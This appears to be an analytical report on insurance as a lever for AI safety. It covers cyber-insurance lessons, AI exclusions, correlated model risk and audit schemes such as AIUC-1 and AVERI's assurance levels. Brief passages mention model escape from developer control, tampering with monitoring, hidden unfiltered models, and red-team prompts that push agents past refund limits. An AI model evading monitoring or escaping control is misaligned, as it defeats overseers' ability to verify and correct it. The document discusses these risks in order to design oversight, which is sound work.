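Cohen and Dehejia studied people who bought car insurance because a new law required it. Simply comparing places with many and few uninsured drivers could be misleading, because more people might buy insurance where the roads are dangerous. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a typical level of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point by which the share fell.

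Together those figures suggest that a compulsory insurance law would raise deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, the results were unclear, and even the direction of the effect changed with the method. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured may have taken more care to avoid being caught, which would hide some of the harm. The evidence that insurance itself makes drivers careless is therefore stronger than the evidence that compulsory insurance laws cause more deaths overall.

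They also examined no-fault laws, which make drivers claim from their own insurers after a crash and limit their right to sue each other. They estimate that these laws raised deaths by about 6%. Other researchers disagree, and Trout reviewed the field and found no conclusive evidence that accidents increased. A later study, *On the Road Again*, found that when states required drivers to buy larger policies between 1982 and 2006, death rates tended to rise.

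No-fault rules seem to have worked better in factories than on the roads. Workers' compensation made employers, who controlled the machines, pay for more injuries. No-fault car laws reduced what careless drivers owed their victims, and insurers had little control over how anyone drove.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the main reason to doubt that insurers will make AI safer. It began in the early 2000s, after California required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims sued, and companies wanted help with the legal bills. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The government hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers had done to encourage sprinklers.

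Cyber insurance mostly did not make customers safer, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, asking for example whether they encrypted their data, but usually did not check the answers. A company could honestly say that it required a second proof of identity at login but have forgotten some old accounts that lacked this protection, and an attacker would need only one of them to get in.

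Most insurers therefore based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so better security rarely lowered the premium.

Competition discouraged insurers from examining customers' security more closely. Suppose one insurer spends $20,000 testing a customer's network before selling it a $50,000 policy. A rival that relies on a questionnaire can offer a lower price and win the customer. The rival may pay more in claims later, but in a fast-growing market it can collect a lot of premiums first. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to save money in the same way.

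Insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. They supplied the lawyers who kept investigators' findings from customers, and according to Schwarcz and Wolff, they may also avoid collecting detailed reports because victims could use them in court. An insurer that doesn't know how attackers got in can't work out which defence would have stopped them. In 2022 the government stopped waiting for insurers to gather this information and passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report attacks.

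Insurance can also encourage criminals. Someone who holds a company's data for ransom may demand more after learning that an insurer will pay. Trout notes the same danger with kidnap insurance, although insurers there have worked hard to limit it.

#### The reply

Trout accepts many of these criticisms but thinks cyber insurers have started to solve the problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and the cloud companies that host those systems sometimes help. Insurers also largely agree on certain defences customers must have, including a second proof of identity at login and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with helping to make such login checks standard.

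Regulation was changing at the same time. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says insurers' advice improved as they gathered more data, but that the government also took a more active role after an attack on a major US oil pipeline. Allen, however, says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security.

Trout's figures show that cyber insurance makes money, but not that it prevents attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. The proportion jumped in 2020 and 2021, then returned to its earlier level after insurers had sharply raised their prices. If an insurer doubles its premiums and its claims stay the same, the proportion halves without any customer becoming safer. Insurers also excluded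 or limited cover for some of the largest disasters.

Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic, which sent millions of people to work from home on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to a surge in ransom attacks that insurers failed to predict, and say the surge began in 2019, before the pandemic. If they are right about the date, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

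A comparison like the one in Michigan would be more useful. It would count successful attacks on similar companies that faced different insurance requirements. Until one exists, it is reasonable to think that insurers helped spread a few basic defences, but not that they made companies much safer overall.

### What the successes share, and how AI compares

Insurers did most to improve safety when the law was clear about who would pay for an accident. Tank owners, employers and nuclear plant operators all had to pay for certain harms and, in most cases, show in advance that they could pay. An AI developer can still dispute whether it was careless and whether the customer was to blame, and no general law in the United States requires it to buy insurance.

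The precautions were also easy to inspect. An insurer can confirm that a tank has two walls or that a machine has a guard, and long experience shows that both prevent accidents. Trout points out that insurers can test AI models for weaknesses by attacking them, which costs far less than testing reactors. But a new model may behave differently from the one they tested, and there is no long record of accidents to show which safeguards prevent the worst outcomes.

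Limited competition helped in nuclear power, where ANI could insist on inspections without losing customers to a less strict rival. But tank insurers in Michigan charged according to risk even though several companies competed for customers. Checking a tank's age costs almost nothing, so no insurer could gain much by skipping it. Checking an AI developer properly would be expensive, and several start-ups already compete to sell AI insurance, so the market could easily develop as cyber insurance did.

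Insurers also made more effort when they had a lot to lose on each customer. American Nuclear Insurers could justify sending engineers to a nuclear plant because a single accident might use up the whole policy. A frontier developer could cause losses at least as large, but an insurer that promises to pay only a small part of them has much less reason to find out how likely they are.

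## Are insurers pricing AI risk or refusing it?

Insurers are doing both, but as of December 2026 refusal seems to be spreading faster. A growing number of ordinary business policies exclude AI risks, while a few specialists sell separate cover, usually with limits of no more than $50 million. Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not enough to cover their largest lawsuits, let alone a catastrophe.

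### Cover for businesses that use AI

Until recently, a company whose AI system hurt someone could usually claim on its ordinary liability policy, because nothing in the policy ruled it out. The insurer was covering the risk without charging for it or asking about it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had found themselves covering hacking in the same way 20 years earlier. They then excluded it from ordinary policies and sold cyber insurance separately.

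In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that protects a business when it injures someone or damages property. Lyons explains that one form, CG 40 47, removes cover for harm "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. It applies to physical harm and to "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

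W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It applies to all AI, not only generative AI, even when someone other than the policyholder was using it.

Lyons describes a case in which a factory's badly calibrated camera system approves a whole batch of defective products. The system sorts products and doesn't obviously create content, so the factory could argue that ISO's exclusion doesn't apply. Wording like Berkley's would leave little room for that argument.

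### What an exclusion does to a claim

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that a tall bookcase doesn't need fixing to the wall. The bookcase falls on a child, and a court awards the family $1.5 million. Under an ordinary policy with a $2 million limit, the insurer would pay the damages and the shop's legal fees, which might be $300,000. With ISO's exclusion in the policy, the insurer could refuse to pay either, and the shop would owe $1.8 million. If the shop couldn't afford that, the family wouldn't receive all of its compensation.

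The shop could challenge the refusal. American courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, and they read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. But many courts read "arising out of" broadly, so the exclusion may apply even if AI played only some part in the injury. If an employee had drafted the assembly instructions with AI and then deleted the safety warning by hand, both sides would have a case. Lyons expects the new exclusions to cause many such disputes.

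The shop might also try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the AI. But suppliers' contracts often cap their liability, and Allen says these caps leave the remaining risk with the businesses that use the technology. An exclusion in the shop's policy therefore moves most of the loss from the insurer to the shop, and little of it to the developer.

### How far the exclusions have spread

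More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to Allen. Allen also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from the subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Most business policies last a year, so a new exclusion usually reaches the customer at the next renewal.

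It is hard to find out how many policies already exclude generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that data showed 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. By September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of general liability policies with the exclusion in the thousands. Millions of American businesses have liability insurance, so this would be a small share of the market, although the data may be incomplete. Most insurers still didn't mention AI in their policies, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

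The trend towards excluding AI risk is clearer than its size. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen thinks that exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals.

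### What specialists will cover

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, is the clearest case of an insurer pricing AI risk. Its experts examine a customer's model and base the premium on how often the model makes mistakes, according to the Geneva Association (2025), an insurer-funded research body. Some Munich Re policies pay for the customer's own losses when a model performs badly, without anyone having to sue. Allen describes a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated before insuring it.

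Insurers can price policies against an AI tool's routine errors because these errors are frequent and easy to count. If a screening tool is expected to misjudge 2% of applications, and a policy pays out when the rate passes 4%, the insurer can run the tool on thousands of old applications and see how much the error rate varies. It cannot price catastrophic failures this way because there are not thousands of past catastrophes on which to test a model.

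Other specialists cover legal claims. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back Armilla's policies, which pay legal costs and damages when AI makes errors, including inventing facts. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sell specialist policies, and Testudo compiles data on AI lawsuits. The London insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley, another London insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI before it agrees to cover them.

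Customers have to read these policies closely. AXA XL, for example, offers an addition to its cyber insurance that covers corrupted training data and some breaches of the EU AI Act. The Geneva Association notes that the addition is meant mainly for companies that develop their own generative AI, and might not help a company that only uses ChatGPT.

Specialist insurers' coverage limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to Allen. Coverage of that size may justify testing a hiring tool or a customer-service chatbot, but not research into whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

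The market is also small. Kenneally said most companies haven't bought a policy specifically for AI. In August, according to Rosanes, no "admitted" insurer offered a product to replace the cover that the exclusions removed. An admitted insurer is licensed by a state, and if it fails, a state fund usually pays some of its customers' claims. Deloitte has forecast that AI insurance could be worth $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032, which is less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

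### Cover for developers

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to Allen. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much as it might need for the lawsuits it could face. The reported cover equals 0.5% of the $60 billion that, according to Semafor, OpenAI had raised by October 2025.

Cover of that size is usually split among several insurers. If ten insurers had each promised OpenAI $30 million, none would have much reason to pay for a thorough investigation of the company, and each might hope another would do it.

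EconoFact points out that it is unclear how much of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement Anthropic had to pay itself. The shortfall in its insurance isn't strong evidence that insurers were refusing AI risk, because many liability policies exclude copyright claims or deliberate wrongdoing for every kind of business. The shortfall does show how easily a rich developer can manage without full cover. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, so the whole settlement would have taken about ten weeks of it.

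Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring", which means setting aside investors' money to pay future claims. A developer that does this still has a reason to avoid accidents, since it pays for them itself. But no outside insurer inspects it or can threaten to cancel its policy.

#### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe might exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity. It had a legal reason to do so, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus left out. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the passage, which doesn't estimate how large a loss would exceed that capacity.

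Still, the warning is plausible. American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, which has to back every home, car and business policy they have sold. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up all of it. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, a fiftieth of that loss.

#### Insurance for directors

Anthropic may find it harder to do without directors' and officers' insurance, which covers lawsuits against the people who run a company. Sellers reports that the prospectus disclosed rising costs for it.

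A company's cash cannot always replace directors' liability insurance. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a company generally cannot pay a settlement on its directors' behalf if shareholders have sued them in the company's name, but insurance can. Without that protection, qualified people might refuse to join the board, so an insurer that demanded better safety oversight as a condition of cover might well get it. But Berkley's exclusion applies to this type of policy, and an insurer that uses it gives up the chance to bargain over conditions. Since 2022, Delaware has also let companies provide the cover through a captive, an insurer that they own themselves.

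### Why insurers hold back

In 1982 the insurance theorist Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. The Geneva Association applied them to businesses that use generative AI. The last column shows which criteria received the worst rating, meaning that the risk violates them under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | The difficulty with generative AI | Worst rating |
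|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | |
| Maximum possible loss is manageable | Faulty code could disrupt services on a huge scale | Yes |
| Average loss is manageable | Fines and damage to reputation could be large | Yes |
| Losses are frequent enough to measure | There is little data so far | |
| Insurer and customer have similar information | Insurers struggle to check the risk or how a business manages it | Yes |
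| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Extra charges for uncertainty may be too much for small businesses | |
| Limits are acceptable | Insurers may not offer high limits | |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content | |
| Cover is legally permissible | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | |

Allen's summary of this assessment lists loss frequency among the worst problems, but the Geneva Association's own summary lists average loss instead. In its full report, the association expects losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. It also admits that the ratings are subjective.

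Insurers can already see that past lawsuits are a poor guide to future ones. US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% in the latest year, according to Testudo data cited by Allen, so an insurer that expected the previous year's number to repeat would have predicted less than half the actual total.

Poor information may be the hardest problem to fix. A cyber insurer can scan a company's systems from outside, but Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the association's report, points out that AI mostly operates inside companies, where outsiders can't see it. Checking for standard cyber defences doesn't help much either, since by Kenneally's count they would have made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, according to Hinton. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers published test scores poorly suited to underwriting (Risk & Insurance, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque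 Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*).

There are also signs of adverse selection. In early 2025, the association surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries. Those that used generative AI most often, or had already suffered severe failures, were the most interested in cover. Frequent users may just have more to insure, but an insurer that can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones has to assume it will attract both.

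The association's ratings apply to businesses that use AI, and a frontier developer would probably rate worse on the size of the largest possible loss. A shop's chatbot that gives dangerous advice puts that shop's customers at risk, but a flaw in the underlying model could endanger the customers of every business that relies on it.

### When many policies depend on one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. On average it will pay ten claims a year, or $10 million.

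If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay more than $19 million in only one year in 200. It therefore needs the $10 million it expects to pay, plus about $9 million in reserve.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw, with a 1% chance of appearing each year, that would produce a claim on every policy at once. The average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To survive that year, it needs $990 million in reserve, 110 times as much as before.

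If shareholders again want an extra return of 6 percentage points on the reserve, a $9 million reserve adds $540 to the price of each policy, and a $990 million reserve adds $59,400. The table adds these amounts to the $10,000 expected claim and leaves out staff and other costs. It also shows a case in which customers are divided equally among three models that fail independently.

| 1,000 policies with $1 million limits | Average yearly claims | Claims to withstand (1-in-200-year standard) | Premium per policy |
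|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | $10 million | $19 million | About $10,500 |
| Three models, each used by a third of customers | $10 million | $333 million | About $29,400 |
| One model used by every customer | $10 million | $1 billion | About $69,400 |

Each customer is equally risky in all three cases, yet the premium in the last is more than six times the premium in the first. Selling more policies doesn't help when every customer depends on one model, because a second thousand policies doubles the possible loss to $2 billion.

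The one-model case is deliberately extreme. Businesses use the same model for different tasks and have different safeguards, so a flaw would probably affect only some of them. If it led to claims from 5% of customers, the insurer would pay $50 million, which is much easier to survive. But nobody has enough experience to say whether 5% is a better guess than 50%. Allen says no insurer has yet credibly priced this risk, and compares it to terrorism or a pandemic.

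Insurers also have to work out which of their policies a single failure would affect. One faulty model might lead to claims on cyber, professional liability and general liability policies at the same time. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, has described six families of AI events to help them identify the affected policies.

An insurer can limit correlated losses without excluding AI altogether. At the time of the CrowdStrike failure, many cyber policies covered lost income only after an outage had lasted several hours, which reduced what insurers had to pay. An insurer could also set low limits or cap how many of its customers rely on the same model. Specialists probably offer small limits partly to control correlated losses.

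### Whether refusal restrains AI companies

Allen argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. His best example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed.

No general US law requires a company to have AI insurance before it uses a chatbot. Some customers require their suppliers to have liability insurance, but the certificate they are shown usually doesn't list the policy's exclusions, so a supplier could lose its AI coverage and still appear to meet the requirement.

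Many businesses don't seem to know that they have lost cover for AI, and an exclusion they haven't noticed won't slow their use of it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked.

In the Geneva Association's survey, over 90% of businesses said they needed cover for generative AI losses, and more than two-thirds said they would pay higher premiums for it. Nearly all of them were already using the technology, although dedicated cover was scarce. This suggests that most companies won't wait for dedicated cover before adopting AI. But the survey took place before ISO issued its exclusions, when many of these businesses may have had silent cover, so adoption could still slow later.

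A business that does know about an exclusion may become more careful. The furniture shop had little financial reason to check its chatbot's advice while its insurer covered mistakes at no extra charge. Once the shop has to pay for them itself, it has more reason to check, although its losses are limited to what it owns. This is a benefit of refusal, because silent cover created moral hazard and did nothing to offset it.

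The effect on developers is much weaker because ISO's exclusion applies to generative AI in general, however safe a particular model is. If exclusions made customers nervous enough to cut Anthropic's sales by 2%, it would lose about $650 million a year at its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, far more than the premium on any policy it could realistically buy. But it couldn't win those sales back with better safeguards.

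Smaller AI companies that can't find an insurer may lose corporate customers, whereas a developer with $131 billion can promise to pay its customers' losses itself. Insurers' refusal to cover AI risk could therefore give the largest developers an advantage over smaller competitors, even though the largest developers are most able to cause a catastrophe.

Insurers would have more influence over developers if their exclusions distinguished between models. For example, an insurer could exclude generative AI unless the model had passed an agreed set of safety tests. A developer whose model failed would then risk losing customers to one whose model passed, even if neither developer bought insurance itself.

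## What would an insurer or buyer check that a public safety statement does not show?

An insurer or buyer would check whether a developer's safeguards work in all its products, whether they keep working, and who pays if the developer's answers are false. Public safety statements mostly describe what a developer plans to do and how its models performed in its own tests. Several schemes offer outside checks, but the one most closely tied to insurance is much more thorough in testing for ordinary product failures than for catastrophic ones.

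### What developers publish, and what an insurer would ask

Developers describe their safety work in frameworks, blog posts and system cards (reports on how a new model behaved in tests). The law now requires some of these publications. They sometimes include outside evidence. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

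But the same review found that companies often leave out how outsiders tested a model, and sometimes don't name the testers. Developers also rarely publish a detailed account of the attacks they are guarding against. They have a good reason to withhold this for biological weapons, because explaining how a filter fails would help someone get past it.

If a developer says, "Our safeguards block help with biological weapons," an insurer would first need to know which models this covers. The developer might run a public chatbot with strict filters, a version with fewer restrictions for a government customer, and a research version with no filters. The statement could be true only of the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of assuming it covers all three "portfolio blindness".

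The insurer would also want to know what the developer means by "block". If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is not enough to build a weapon. The developer may also ban the attacker after a few tries, so the insurer would need to ask how quickly it bans attackers.

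A design document can show that engineers built a filter, but an insurer would need logs to check whether it was running in a given month. The logs would have to show when staff switched the filter off, for which customers, and who approved it. The insurer could then interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedure when a release is late.

An insurer would also ask for a history of incidents and near misses, and for notice before the developer loosens a filter or replaces a model. It would want the contract to include a remedy in case any of the developer's answers were untrue.

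### One claim in four documents

The developer could make the same claim about biological weapons in a system card, an insurance application, an audit and a sales contract. In the contract it would be a warranty, a promise that the claim is true.

| | Who checks | What counts as proof | Who sees it | Cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Test results the developer chooses to publish | Everyone | Possible fines, lawsuits and lost trust |
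| Insurance application | Often nobody until there is a claim | A signed answer, perhaps with documents | The insurer and broker | The insurer may cancel the policy from its first day |
| Audit | An independent auditor | The auditor's own tests, plus logs and interviews | The developer's board; outsiders may get a summary | A critical report or a lost certificate |
| Contract warranty | The buyer, if the contract allows it | Whatever the contract specifies | The buyer and seller | Damages or an end to the contract, often with a cap |

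A warranty helps the buyer, who generally has to prove only that the statement was untrue, not that the developer was careless. But it does little for the victims of a biological attack. Suppose a hospital group pays $10 million a year for a model, and the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fees. If a terrorist used the same model to cause $5 billion of harm, the hospital group could recover at most $10 million, and only for its own losses. The victims could not use the warranty, because they have no contract with the developer.

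### Travelers v. International Control Services

In a 2022 court case, the insurer Travelers had relied on a signed answer in an application for cyber cover. The applicant was International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The application form included a question on whether ICS required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for "administrative or privileged access". According to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, ICS answered yes and its chief executive signed the application.

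Travelers had reason to look more closely because hackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that ICS disclosed the attack when it applied and said it had since improved its security.

The policy began in April 2022, and criminals attacked ICS with ransomware the next month. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used the second login check only for its firewall, not its servers. It denied the claim and, in July, asked a federal court to declare the $1 million policy void, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

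Taft thought that Travelers might struggle to prove its case, but in August the two sides agreed to cancel the policy from its first day, so the court never had to decide what the question meant. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that, under the agreement, the policy would not pay "any person or entity" for any past or future claim. Anyone the attack had harmed could therefore no longer seek compensation under that policy.

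An insurer that can cancel a policy over a false answer may find it unprofitable to check answers before selling the policy. Suppose it has 100 applicants, and one has given a false answer that will lead to a $1 million claim. Checking all of them at $5,000 each would cost $500,000, which is worthwhile if the insurer would otherwise have to pay the claim. But if it can cancel the policy and avoid the claim for $100,000 in legal fees, it saves money by waiting to check until someone files a claim. The research firm Forrester drew the opposite lesson from the case, arguing in *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations* that failing to validate customers' answers is costly for both sides.

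Some US states stop car insurers from using a driver's false application to deny compulsory cover to an injured stranger. If lawmakers adopted a similar rule for AI, insurers would have a reason to check developers' answers before selling a policy.

An AI developer could easily make the same kind of mistake as ICS. Thinking of its public chatbot, it might truthfully answer that its safeguards block help with biological weapons, even though staff could still use an unfiltered version. An insurer could improve the application form by asking for a list of every model that anyone can use without the filter. A rich developer would also fear losing its policy much less than a small manufacturer would.

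### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to link checking directly to insurance. It offers liability insurance, a standard called AIUC-1, and audits against that standard, according to Fortune (2025). The standard applies to AI agents and has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

*What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm accredited to use the standard, describes how certification works. The company being certified first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff compare the company's practices with the standard and help it fix any gaps. AIUC then tests the agent with simulated attacks, and the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. This usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC issues the certificate, tests the agent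 again every quarter, and requires a new audit every year. The company chooses its auditor and, as is normal for such certificates, pays for the work.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. The company has to show which payment tools the agent can use, how much it can spend, and that it records each use. A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors must review the code, settings and logs of the working product, and that each agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

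An insurer can use a few thousand tests to estimate how often ordinary failures will occur. If a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts to obtain an improper refund and none succeeds, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would work. This estimate holds for real use only if customers and criminals try similar tricks.

The standard offers much less on biological weapons. Under requirement F002, companies must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. The main evidence it lists is test results from the underlying model's developer. Monitoring the agent's conversations for signs of weapons development is optional. An insurer that tried to verify the claim through this requirement could therefore end up relying on the developer's system card again.

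A small company that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model can't inspect how the developer trained it. The company could add biological risks to its own list of dangers for outside testers to examine every quarter, but its certificate would still reveal little about the developer's other products.

The scheme does seem to help companies get ordinary cover. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its certificate allowed "leading insurers" to write AI-specific cover for the first time (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). AIUC's own policies cover up to $50 million (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*), which is at the top of the usual range for specialists.

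### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. A company has to assess its risks, assign responsibilities, write policies and review whether staff follow them. The company also has to list which of the standard's controls apply to it and justify leaving out the others. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year, and the company pays the certifier. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one.

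A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, requires the certifiers themselves to have the skills to assess organisations that develop or use AI, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). It is also meant to make their audits more consistent, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025).

For the claim about biological weapons, a certifier could confirm that the developer had assessed the danger, put someone in charge of the filter and reviewed it on schedule. The certifier could confirm all of this even if the filter failed half the time, because the standard covers how a company manages AI and does not require the certifier to attack its models. The standard covers catastrophic risk only as far as the company's own risk assessment does.

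### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing scheme for frontier developers. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of these companies. The scheme covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It has four levels, each giving auditors more time and access than the last.

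| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Hidden systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, incident records and staff in different departments | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
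| 3 | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors could try to get help with a biological weapon and report whether they succeeded. At level 2, they would also repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that customers were using the model they had examined. Level 3 auditors could watch the developer's decisions about the filter as it made them. At level 4, they would look for a secret copy of the model without the filter.

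Even a favourable level 1 report would give an insurer only limited assurance. In the paper's sample conclusion, auditors "found no evidence" of reliable help with cyberattacks in three weeks of testing. That does not prove the safeguards work, because a more skilled attacker with more time might get further.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues counted that review among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, but only if substantial investment began soon.

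The developer could easily afford any of these audits, but the cost matters more to insurers. If ten insurers split OpenAI's $300 million of cover equally and charged 8% of the limit, each would collect $2.4 million a year. A $1 million audit would use more than 40% of one insurer's premium. If all ten shared the cost, it would take about 4% of their combined premiums, so they would have reason to commission one together.

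### Licensed verifiers and evaluators inside developers

Allen recommends that governments license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check companies against agreed standards. He argues that once insurers could confirm that a customer's controls exist, the other obstacles to insuring AI would be easier to remove. His proposal resembles Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators. The standards would determine what the verifiers tested, how often, and whether they covered catastrophes. The companies being checked would probably pay for the verification.

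Governments could make verification compulsory or reward companies that volunteer. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let developers use certification by a state-approved private body as a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. This defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. But victims could lose compensation if the verifier made a mistake, and the developer's insurer would have less reason to check the verifier's work.

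Evaluators could also work inside a developer for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. At an AI company, evaluators could see internal models that are never released and ask about a change to a filter on the day it was made. The outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could examine only 18 days of activity.

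Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to protect the developer's secrets. Evaluators could work in the developer's offices on monitored computers, and only some would see the most sensitive material. The level 3 audits they propose would come closest to a permanent presence and would cover catastrophic risks, and someone other than the developer would fund them. Evaluators who spend years among the same people may become reluctant to criticise them, so Brundage and colleagues want limits on moving between auditors and developers.

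### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard warning against letting companies pay for their own assessments. Banks that turned mortgages into bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds, and could go to another agency if they disliked the result. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

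In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser sees a similar danger in AIUC's scheme, because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict, since it would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses.

That is a reasonable answer, but the 2008 crisis shows its limits. Some insurers had guaranteed payments on complex mortgage securities, which made those securities look safer and easier to sell. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that these insurers misjudged the risk and suffered heavy losses. Having their own money at stake did not prevent the mistake. AIUC says other insurers back its policies, so it may bear only part of any loss.

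The people in this field also know one another well. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC. Dattani, another AIUC founder, sits on METR's board, according to Trout and colleagues, and is one of the many co-authors of the AVERI paper. An insurer should know about these connections before relying on a certificate, though they don't prove that anyone has been lenient.

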